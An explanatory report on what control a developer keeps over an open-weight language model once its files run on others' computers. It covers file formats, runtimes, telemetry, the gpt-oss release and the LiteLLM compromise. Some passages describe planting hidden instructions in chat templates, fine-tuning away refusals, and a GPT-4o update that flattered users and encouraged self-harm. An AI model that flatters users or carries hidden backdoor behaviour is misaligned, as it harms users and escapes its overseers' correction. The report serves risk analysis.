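# Who controls a model once its files are on someone else's computer

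## What a model file contains and what it takes to run one

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. To train it, its developer uses a computer to adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training teach the model to answer questions and to decline some requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. When training ends, the weights are data in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can copy them, post them online or carry them away on a drive.

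An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts their use. Examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one whose weights the developer does not publish, although it may still deliver them to chosen customers. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model "open source". As Bengio and colleagues explain, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and Meta's licences put conditions on use. A licence is legally binding, but it does not stop the files from running on the computer of someone who ignores it.

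Whether a developer keeps any control over a model after handing over its files depends partly on what the files contain and what a computer has to do to run them.

### The parts of a delivered model

A usable language model has four parts: weights, a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template.

The weights take up nearly all the space. They are stored in several hundred rectangular arrays called tensors, each with a name and a fixed place in the calculation. The configuration is a short list of dimensions that a program needs to fit the arrays together. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* reproduces figures from the configuration file for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights, including its 80 layers and 64 "attention heads" per layer.

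The tokenizer converts between text and numbers. It contains a vocabulary of text fragments, called tokens, each with its own number, and rules for splitting text into them. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. A few tokens don't represent text but mark things such as the beginning or end of a sequence.

A model needs a chat template because it receives a conversation as one unbroken sequence of tokens, with no built-in division between the user's words and its own earlier replies. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as a program, usually written in a general-purpose templating language called Jinja2, that lays out the conversation with the markers the model saw in training. A wrong layout makes the answers worse or causes generation to fail. The template runs on every request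 before the model processes anything, so a person who edits it can insert instructions that the user never sees. A later section covers this danger.

### How a model produces an answer

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called *inference*, and the program that does it is called a *runtime*. Suppose someone types a question into a chat window on a computer that holds a copy of Llama 3.1 70B.

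The runtime starts by reading the configuration and loading the weights from disk into memory, usually the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). This is the slowest job, and it happens only once. When a question arrives, the chat template wraps it in markers and the tokenizer turns the result into a list of token numbers.

The runtime then uses each token number to pick out one row of a large table of weights, a list of 8,192 numbers that stands for that token. This list, or vector, passes through the 80 layers in turn. Each layer starts with a step called attention, in which the runtime multiplies the vector by three arrays of weights to get three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to that point, giving token *i* the score *q·kᵢ*/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the shorter vectors (here 128).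 It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, then adds up the values in those proportions. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, describes attention as a way to decide which parts of the prompt matter for the next token and how much. Each layer runs attention in 64 parallel heads with different weights, then puts the result through a second set of multiplications, the feed-forward step.

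After the last layer, one more array of weights converts the vector into a score *zᵢ* for every entry in the vocabulary. The runtime turns the scores into probabilities with the formula *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*). It then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the layers again for the next token. It stops when it picks the token that marks the end of a sequence or when the answer reaches a length limit.

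Each of these steps is arithmetic on numbers already in the machine's memory, and none requires a login, a licence check or a message to the developer. tuananhbui89's *Agent 01*, a set of notes on a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes a working model as a file of parameters plus perhaps a few hundred lines of code, which together can run without an internet connection. In February 2026 Karpathy published MicroGPT, which, according to Julio's *Demystifying AI*, is a single file of about 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small language model without any outside software library.

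The operator (the person or organisation running the copy on hardware it controls) usually downloads the files over a network. If the operator connects the model to a search engine or an email account, the surrounding program makes those connections, acting on text the model has produced. Some runtimes also send usage statistics to their developers, who chose to include this feature, but inference works without it.

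### The layouts of GGUF and safetensors files

Two file formats dominate the distribution of open-weight models. One of them, GGUF, packs all four parts of a model into a single file. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, the file opens with four bytes that spell "GGUF", followed by a version number (currently 3) and the numbers of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata come next, as key-value pairs. One required key gives the model's architecture, such as "llama" or "falcon". Others hold the number of layers, the length of the longest input the model saw in training, the tokenizer's entire vocabulary and, under `tokenizer.chat_template`, the text of the template program.

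A directory of tensors follows the metadata. Each entry gives a tensor's name, dimensions and number format, and the position in the file where its data start. The weights fill the rest of the file, padded so that each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, 32 by default. This layout lets an operating system map the file directly into memory, which makes loading fast. The recommended tensor names correspond to parts of the calculation described above: `token_embd` is the table of token vectors, `attn_q`, `attn_k` and `attn_v` are the arrays used to compute queries, keys and values, and `output` is the array used to score the vocabulary.

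A GGUF file does not describe which operations to perform or in what order. The specification mentions storing such a description, called a "computation graph", only as a possible future extension, so for now a runtime needs its own code for each architecture. The operator can therefore run a model without any software from its developer, provided that somebody has written the code for that architecture. Whoever writes the runtime also influences what is computed from the weights.

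Safetensors, developed by Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for downloading models, is simpler still. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of a header, the header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a script of a few lines that fetches the first 8 bytes and then the header of the file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and prints the list of tensors without downloading any weights. The header can hold a few plain-text notes but not a program. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template therefore come in separate files, with names such as `config.json` and `tokenizer.json`.

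Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle, an older format that can run hidden code the moment a user loads a model. The company reported in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that safetensors was the default format on its site by April 2026. The format also protects against malformed files by limiting the header to 100 MB and requiring the tensors to cover the data area with no gaps or overlaps. However, the loader does not check the values of the weights, and Hugging Face warns that a file may contain infinities or entries that are not numbers. A well-formed file can therefore hold weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

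Developers typically publish weights at full precision, and volunteers then convert them into the smaller GGUF files that many people run. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. An operator who downloads one is often relying on both the developer and a stranger who converted the file.

### llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM

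The best-known runtime for personal computers is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023 with the stated aim of running a model on a MacBook. *20th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original notice, in which Gerganov said the program "was hacked in an evening". It now runs on ordinary processors, Apple's chips and GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. When a model is too big for the GPU, llama.cpp can split the work between the GPU and the main processor.

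llama.cpp's *README.md* gives the command `llama-cli -m my_model.gguf` for running a file already on the disk, and a variant with `-hf` in place of `-m` that downloads the model from Hugging Face first. Only the variant needs a network connection, and only to download the file.

Ollama is a more convenient layer on top of llama.cpp. The user types the name of a model, and Ollama fetches the files, stores them and starts a chat. Intelligibberish's *llama.cpp Joins Hugging Face* (2026) names Ollama among dozens of tools that use llama.cpp.

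vLLM does a different job. It is for servers that answer many people at once, so it handles requests in batches and can spread one model over several GPUs. The settings in vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a guide to serving a later Meta model of the same size, give a fair idea of its concerns: how many sequences to process together, and how much of each GPU's memory to use. A company that wants to offer an open-weight model to its own staff or customers would more likely choose vLLM than Ollama.

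All three are free and open source. An operator who has installed one can keep using that version for as long as the hardware lasts, without any involvement from the model's developer.

### Memory and hardware for a model with 70 billion weights

In practice, memory limits the operator. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB. Willison (2023), in *23rd November 2023*, relays this calculation from Karpathy to explain the file size of Llama 70B.

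*Quantisation* shrinks the files by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the runtime cannot recover the original weights exactly, and the model may lose some quality. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter, from 140 GB to 35 GB for Llama-3 70B, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026).

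Real files are somewhat larger than that. In one of GGUF's 4-bit types, every block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to about 39 GB. Some tensors may also stay at higher precision. Hivenet, which rents out GPUs, puts Nvidia's 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B at about 42.7 GB.

The weights are not the whole requirement. During the loop described above, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one step to the next, and the runtime keeps them in a store called the KV cache so as not to compute them again. In Llama 3.1 70B the 64 heads of each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. The cost per token, as MinIO works it out, is

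2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 KiB. A conversation of 4,096 tokens, a few thousand words, needs 1.25 GiB. One that fills the model's limit of 131,072 tokens needs 40 GiB, which is more than the 4-bit weights themselves. Each further conversation running at the same time needs its own cache. For rough planning, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add about 20% to the size of the model.

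By that rule the 16-bit version needs about 168 GB. A single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory, would hold the weights but leave only 1 GB for everything else, so the operator needs two. Solaiman and colleagues give early 2025 prices of about $32,000 for the H200 and about $25,000 for the older H100, which has 80 GB. They warn that hardware costs fluctuate heavily, but at those prices the two H200s would cost roughly $64,000, not including the rest of the server.

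The 4-bit version fits on equipment that a hobbyist might own. apxml's *Llama 3.1 70B*, a page of hardware requirements, puts the memory needed for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens at 37.6 GB. It lists three machines with enough memory: one with a 48 GB Nvidia A40 card, one with two 24 GB RTX 4090 gaming cards, and an Apple computer with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. Two of the newer RTX 5090 cards, with 64 GB in total, would also hold Nvidia's 42.7 GB file, but they couldn't also fit a cache for the longest conversations.

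Larger models cost far more to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times the size, needs 810 GB for its weights at 16 bits and GPUs worth at least $300,000. Many operators rent machines instead of buying them. The cloud company can then switch off the machine, but renting does not give control back to the model's developer.

### What a developer can do when the model stays on its servers

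Most people use AI models without having the files. They type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through an API, an interface for programs. The inference loop is the same, but it runs on the developer's machines, and every question and answer passes through them.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can check who its customers are. The developer can also place filters before and after the model, which are separate programs that block a harmful request or answer even when the model would have let it through.

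In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Users did not have to install anything and could not have kept the faulty version. When a model's weights are published, the developer can only offer a corrected file, and as Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot guarantee that anybody will adopt it. The developer can also publish filters with the weights, but the operator can leave them out.

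Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies examples, and the developer's machines train an adjusted copy on them. The copy stays on the developer's servers, so the customer doesn't gain control of the weights. Toh and Jain point out that if a customer uses fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, the developer can detect the attempt and revoke the resulting model.

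Whoever runs the server has these powers, even if someone else trained the model. A cloud company that offers DeepSeek's R1 can log its customers' requests and cut them off, but DeepSeek cannot. Many operators run a model themselves so that no such host is involved. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the benefits of local hosting include keeping sensitive data private, always getting the same version of the model, and not depending on an outside party.

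### Control channels, built-in influence and the four questions

One way an outsider can have power over a copy of a model is through a *control channel*, a working means for someone other than the operator to observe, stop or change the copy while it runs. A developer's server is a control channel over everyone who uses it. A runtime that accepted commands from its maker would also be one, as would a lock on the files that the supplier had to open at each start. A control channel needs contact with the copy, and cutting that contact ends the outsider's power or, in the case of the lock, stops the model.

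*Built-in influence* is behaviour fixed in the files before delivery, which takes effect without any later contact. Much of it is harmless or openly intended. For example, a downloaded model running on a computer with no network connection can decline to help with a crime because of training its developer finished months before. A hidden instruction in a chat template would work the same way. Disconnecting the machine does not remove built-in influence, but the person who put it there cannot see whether it has worked or adjust it.

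Four questions distinguish these forms of power and apply to each of the cases that follow. They concern what a person is technically able to do. An operator may be able to modify a model even if a contract forbids it.

| Question | A model on its developer's servers | A downloaded copy on the operator's own computer, with no network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The developer, as well as the user | The operator alone |
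| Who can stop it? | The developer, for one customer or for all of them | The operator alone |
| Who can change the model? | The developer, at any time | The operator alone, for that copy |
| Who fixed its behaviour in advance? | The developer | The developer, and anyone who altered the files on the way |

The two columns are extremes, and most real cases fall between them. For example, a copy may run on a connected machine, in a rented data centre, or under a contract that requires the operator to accept updates.

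An operator can undo some of what the developer built into a model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. But the researchers in that experiment knew what they wanted to remove, and an operator who suspects that a model contains something hidden has a harder task. A programmer can read a chat template because it is text, but the weights of Llama 2-Chat 70B are 70 billion numbers, and an operator can't tell from the file format or the runtime how the model will respond to an input that nobody has tried.

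## What OpenAI can still do about gpt-oss now that it is public

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI put the weights of two language models online for anyone to download. Its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights, more than Llama 3.1 70B, but takes up only 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB). The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained it to work with most of its weights stored at 4.25 bits each, so the whole model fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

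The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the files, even commercially. In September 2025 the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* showed 3,626,226 downloads in the previous month and listed 62 fine-tuned versions and 54 quantised ones.

In the model card, OpenAI acknowledged that once it released the weights, it could not add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrained the model to do harm. The same is true of any copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI still has some indirect means of influence, a few of which affect some users.

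### How OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o

Three months earlier, OpenAI had used both of those powers on GPT-4o, after an update made the ChatGPT model flatter people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching usage and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

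OpenAI could do all this because it ran the servers. With gpt-oss, the operator sees the conversations, writes the system prompt and keeps the files. Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast between the two models and conclude that the gpt-oss release was irreversible.

### Removing the files or restricting downloads

OpenAI could delete its gpt-oss page from Hugging Face. This would make the model harder for new users to find, and Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. But everyone who had already downloaded it would keep a working copy, and the modified versions in other people's accounts would stay online.

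Before the launch, OpenAI arranged for Ollama, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and several other companies to distribute the model too. A cloud company that runs gpt-oss for its customers can cut them off. If OpenAI persuaded the big hosts to drop the model, many people would lose access, but people running it on their own hardware would still have it.

Files can also circulate without a hub (a website that distributes models). In December 2023 the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model by posting a link on the social network X for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. BitTorrent splits files into small pieces, which downloaders also send to one another. The link contains a short code, computed from a description of the files, that lets a downloader find others who have them and check that each piece is genuine. There is no central server to switch off, so the model stays available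 as long as the people online have all the pieces between them. OpenAI released gpt-oss through a hub, but anyone who has the files can share them over BitTorrent, and the licence permits it.

It is also too late for a gated download, in which the hub gives the files only to people the publisher has approved. Gating the official gpt-oss page now would only inconvenience people who hadn't looked for the files elsewhere. If OpenAI had gated the download from the first day, it would have had a list of recipients and could have turned some applicants away, but it would still have depended on every approved recipient not to republish the files.

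Hubs and hosting companies can do more than OpenAI can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes identity checks and usage monitoring by these companies as the main controls left after a release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. It acknowledges that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face also struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, because they host so many.

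### Corrected versions, filters and refusals

If OpenAI found a fault in gpt-oss, it could publish a repaired file, but it could not make anyone install it. It has no list of operators to notify, and anyone who had fine-tuned the original would have to repeat the work on the new version. Operators would have good reason to install the repair if the fault spoiled their own results, but anyone exploiting the fault would keep the old file.

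OpenAI also offers filters called gpt-oss-safeguard, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content according to a policy the operator supplies. A business with a public chatbot could use one to screen questions and answers. Anyone with the weights can leave such a filter out, but Tse and colleagues still consider filters useful because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on. The filter models are also open-weight, so OpenAI cannot control their use. OpenAI does not intend them to be used as chatbots, but it tested how they behave as chatbots because an operator could use them that way.

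Every copy of gpt-oss is trained to refuse dangerous requests, because the effects of that training are stored in the weights, but an operator can remove them with further training. OpenAI's researchers did this before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

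Removing the model's refusals takes skill and equipment that most users lack, but one competent team can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### What OpenAI can observe

The gpt-oss files send no data back to OpenAI. According to an OpenAI help page, the company doesn't offer the model through its own API either, so it has no gpt-oss customers of its own to observe.

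OpenAI does have some indirect signs of how people use gpt-oss. The download count is one, but a single operator may download the files many times, and another may copy one download onto a thousand machines. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also examine modified versions on public hubs, share incident reports, and study abuse of comparable hosted models for patterns that may recur on private copies. But modified versions on a hub show only what people are willing to publish, and people with the most to hide have a reason to avoid ChatGPT, where OpenAI can see what they attempt. Tse and colleagues say that these methods do not close the gap in what developers can see. A developer can also hide identifying marks in the weights, which a later section discusses.

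Break-ins at South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 give some idea of how investigators find out which models an attacker used. Park reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) that by mid-October the country's Financial Services Commission had linked suspected AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) to attacks on 16 firms and the exposure of about 100,000 personal records. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected.

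The security company CrowdStrike announced in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it had traced computers associated with the campaign. According to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically probes systems for weaknesses, mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The attacker also ran Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

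The attacker had left folders containing session records open to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Without this carelessness, investigators would have had much less evidence. According to Lee, police had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, and the attacker had used most of them as cover.

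However, the attacker was probably not running a private copy of the DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker likely got access through a reseller. If so, the requests went through someone else's server, whose operator could have logged them or cut the attacker off. If the reseller merely forwarded requests to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could have done the same. The breaches are therefore evidence that attackers use such models, but weak evidence about the harm done by losing the control channel. The banks' own defences also mattered. Park reported that regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

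### The case for having no control channel

Some operators use gpt-oss because OpenAI has no access to their copies. Before the launch, OpenAI explored uses for the models with partners including AI Sweden, the telephone company Orange and the data company Snowflake. It says one of these uses was hosting the models on a company's own premises for data security. An organisation that may not send its records to an outsider can process them with a model in its own building, and so can one with no reliable internet connection.

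The GPT-4o episode also shows why a company might want its own copy of a model. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI decided when its customers received the flattering version and when to withdraw it. A company with its own copy can test a new version first and stay with the old one if it prefers. It also keeps the model if the supplier goes out of business or drops it as a customer.

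Researchers need the files for some kinds of work. To study how a model reaches an answer, they may have to inspect or alter the numbers inside it, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Having the files also lets them repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights years later. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, and that people can adapt it to languages a commercial developer has neglected.

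The same paper argues that open models help defenders, who can use them to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The South Korean attacks give some support to this argument. Lee reported that the chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that stopping AI attacks would require AI in defence, and that the government might relax the rules separating financial firms' internal networks from outside ones. A bank could, in principle, run an open-weight model inside its protected network and keep that separation in place.

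Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that defenders gain as much as attackers. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard every way in, and current AI tools are not reliable enough for defenders to trust them fully with important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

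The balance depends a good deal on what the model can do and what is already available. At its release, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. Zhang notes that by the end of 2025, an open-weight model from DeepSeek had outscored OpenAI's later GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Even if OpenAI could recall every copy of gpt-oss, a determined attacker could still use stronger models. But each developer can use this argument to justify the next release, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

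### What a developer can do before release

A developer that can't correct a model later has to take more precautions before release. OpenAI's main precaution was to have its own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, act as the attacker. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

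The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 overall and slightly above the best open-weight models of the time on some biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The test is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because training methods and the tools around a model improve while the weights stay the same. Tests can also miss problems, as they did before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small user trial both looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI undid that mistake within a few days, but it could not have undone a similar one in gpt-oss.

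A second precaution is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing then still has to teach it whatever the data left out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had worked by training both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way, to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

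Other researchers have had better results with filtering. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on how the developer filters the data. Halving a dataset is a mild intervention, which may explain OpenAI's disappointing result, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

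The method seems to work best on whole fields of science. It does not reliably make a model less toxic or more likely to refuse, and nobody has established whether it can separate knowledge of attacking computers from knowledge of defending them. It can also fail when someone gives the model the missing information, which a developer can't prevent by changing the weights. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text.

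Developers can also try to train safeguards that survive later tampering, but the results are poor. The inventors of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Even a safeguard that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to remove.

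Staged access is the remaining option. The developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected testers, and publishes the weights only if it is satisfied with the results. Until then, it can fix the model or cancel the release. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it first had selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through an API, and released the weights last.

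Within months, GLM-5.3 appeared in the records of the South Korean attacker. The staging may still have helped, since the testers may have found and fixed other problems. The published accounts also don't establish whether the attacker used the weights or somebody's API, or whether GLM-5.3 contributed anything that another model could not have.

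## What vLLM and Ollama report, and who can reach them

The gpt-oss files send nothing to OpenAI, but the runtime that loads them may send usage data, called *telemetry*, to its own makers. Telemetry gives an outsider a partial view of the copy. To stop or change the copy, an outsider needs a way to send something to the computer running it. The two likely routes are the software updates that the operator installs and the network connection on which the runtime accepts requests.

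### The usage report from vLLM

vLLM sends usage reports unless the operator switches them off. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, they show the project's engineers which hardware and settings are common, so that the engineers can work on those first. The page gives an example from a machine in Google's cloud.

| Part of the report | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A random string of letters and digits |
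| Cloud company | Google |
| Processor | Intel Xeon at 2.20 GHz, count 24 |
| Main memory | About 101 GB |
| Operating system | Linux |
| GPUs | Two Nvidia L4 cards with about 23.6 GB each |
| Model architecture | `OPTForCausalLM`, the design of an early family of Meta models |
| vLLM version | 0.3.2 |
| How the operator started vLLM | From inside a Python program |
| Time | 28 March 2024 |
| Settings | 16-bit numbers, no quantisation, model on a single GPU, up to 90% of GPU memory in use |

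vLLM generates a new identifier each time it starts, so the identifier links the reports from one run but not from different runs. To find the cloud company, the code looks for words such as "amazon" or "google" in system files that describe the machine. The report also includes the values of a few further settings. An older version of vLLM's code lists six of them, one of which records whether vLLM gets its models from ModelScope, a Chinese hub.

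vLLM sends the full report once, when it starts. According to the code in its documentation, it then sends a short message every ten minutes with the identifier, the time and any extra figures that other parts of the program supply. vLLM's *Environment Variables* lists the project's own server, `stats.vllm.ai`, as the default destination, but the operator can substitute another address.

The report has no field for prompts, answers or the name of the model. The architecture narrows down the possibilities, but a fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as the original. If an operator trained a Llama model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the report would look the same.

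vLLM describes the data as anonymous and free of sensitive information. That is mostly fair, but any server that receives a message over the internet also sees the address it came from. A company might also prefer not to tell anyone how many GPUs it has, or for how many hours a day it uses them, which the ten-minute messages would reveal.

An operator can turn the reports off by setting `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS` or `DO_NOT_TRACK` to 1 before starting vLLM, or by creating a file called `do_not_track` in vLLM's settings folder. vLLM saves a copy of every report on the operator's machine, so the operator can read them before deciding whether to turn them off. Blocking the connection also works, because vLLM keeps running when a report fails to send. Since vLLM is open source, anyone can also remove the feature. The company Neural Magic did so in its own version, nm-vllm, and that version's *Environment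 Variables* shows both opt-out settings permanently on.

### Telemetry from Hugging Face, Nvidia and Ollama

Hugging Face collects similar data from some of its software, including TRL, a library for fine-tuning models. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, TRL sends one message whenever a program sets up a training run. The message gives the type of GPU and a range for the number of processes, such as 2–8. It also names the model's architecture if that architecture is publicly known, and otherwise lists it as "other". Hugging Face acknowledges that its server sees the sender's internet address.

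Hugging Face also makes Text Generation Inference, a runtime for servers. According to the company's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, the program reports when it starts, every 15 minutes while it runs, and when it stops, but only if the operator runs it in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs.

Hugging Face's libraries have two settings that limit what they send. `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` stops the usage reports. `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops all contact with the Hugging Face hub, including downloads, so the operator must already have the model's files. The offline setting protects more, because Hugging Face can learn from a download request alone which model somebody at a particular address wants.

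Nvidia added telemetry to its runtime, TensorRT-LLM, more recently. In early 2026, arysef, in *[RFC]: User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, proposed this to users in issue 11659 of the project's public repository. The proposal was based on vLLM's reports. The telemetry would include running time, the number and type of GPUs, the features in use, and the model architecture if it was a known one, but exclude prompts, outputs and lasting identifiers. arysef also asked users whether they would object even if they could opt out.

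Nvidia has since built the feature. Nvidia's *Telemetry* lists 234 settings that the program can report in PyTorch mode and 260 in TensorRT mode. That is far more detailed than vLLM's example, although nearly all of it concerns performance. The values are numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. Nvidia excludes free text, which keeps out file paths and the names of private models.

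By default, the reports go to an Nvidia server every ten minutes, according to Nvidia's description of the format. Nvidia explains in the project's introductory notes that an operator can stop them with an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program), a `do_not_track` file, an option in Python or the command-line flag `--no-telemetry`.

Ollama publishes less detail about what it collects. The company promises in its *FAQ* that it does not see prompts or data when a model runs locally. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) makes the same promise but allows the company to collect the app version, IP addresses, the number of requests and information about model downloads. The policy does not list the individual fields. An older version of the FAQ went further: "We don't collect any data about how you use the model."

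Ollama users also have to check where a model is running, because the program now offers models hosted on Ollama's servers alongside local ones. Prompts to the hosted models leave the user's computer, and the company says it processes these prompts without storing them. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` disables the hosted models and web search.

The developer of LM Studio, another desktop program for running models, says it receives usage information only when someone searches for or downloads a model, when the app checks for updates, or through its optional cloud services. llama.cpp can work offline once the model file is on disk.

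These reports usually go to the runtime's makers, not the model's developer. If a company runs gpt-oss on vLLM, the vLLM project learns about the company's GPUs, but OpenAI receives no report. The exceptions are firms that make both, such as Nvidia, which publishes models as well as TensorRT-LLM and so can receive reports about its own models. OpenAI could read the summaries that vLLM publishes, but these combine data from many operators and would not show what any one of them was doing.

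The reports are also one-way. vLLM's code sends its message and does nothing with the server's reply, so the project could not use the reply to stop a model or alter an answer. This kind of telemetry lets an outsider observe a copy, within narrow limits and with the operator's consent, but not control it. An update to the code could change this.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Operators need updates to fix security flaws and run new models. Each update brings in code that someone else chose. A runtime also depends on many smaller packages with their own maintainers, and anyone who can publish a new version of one can change what the operator's machine does.

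In March 2026, attackers did this with LiteLLM, a free program that gives an organisation a single entry point to many AI models. It can pass requests to hosted models or to the organisation's own vLLM and Ollama servers, so it handles both prompts and passwords. Operators usually install it from PyPI, the main public site for Python packages.

On 19 March attackers took over releases of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their automated build process, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they believe this is how the attackers got in. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so an operator who inspected it there would not have discovered the attack.

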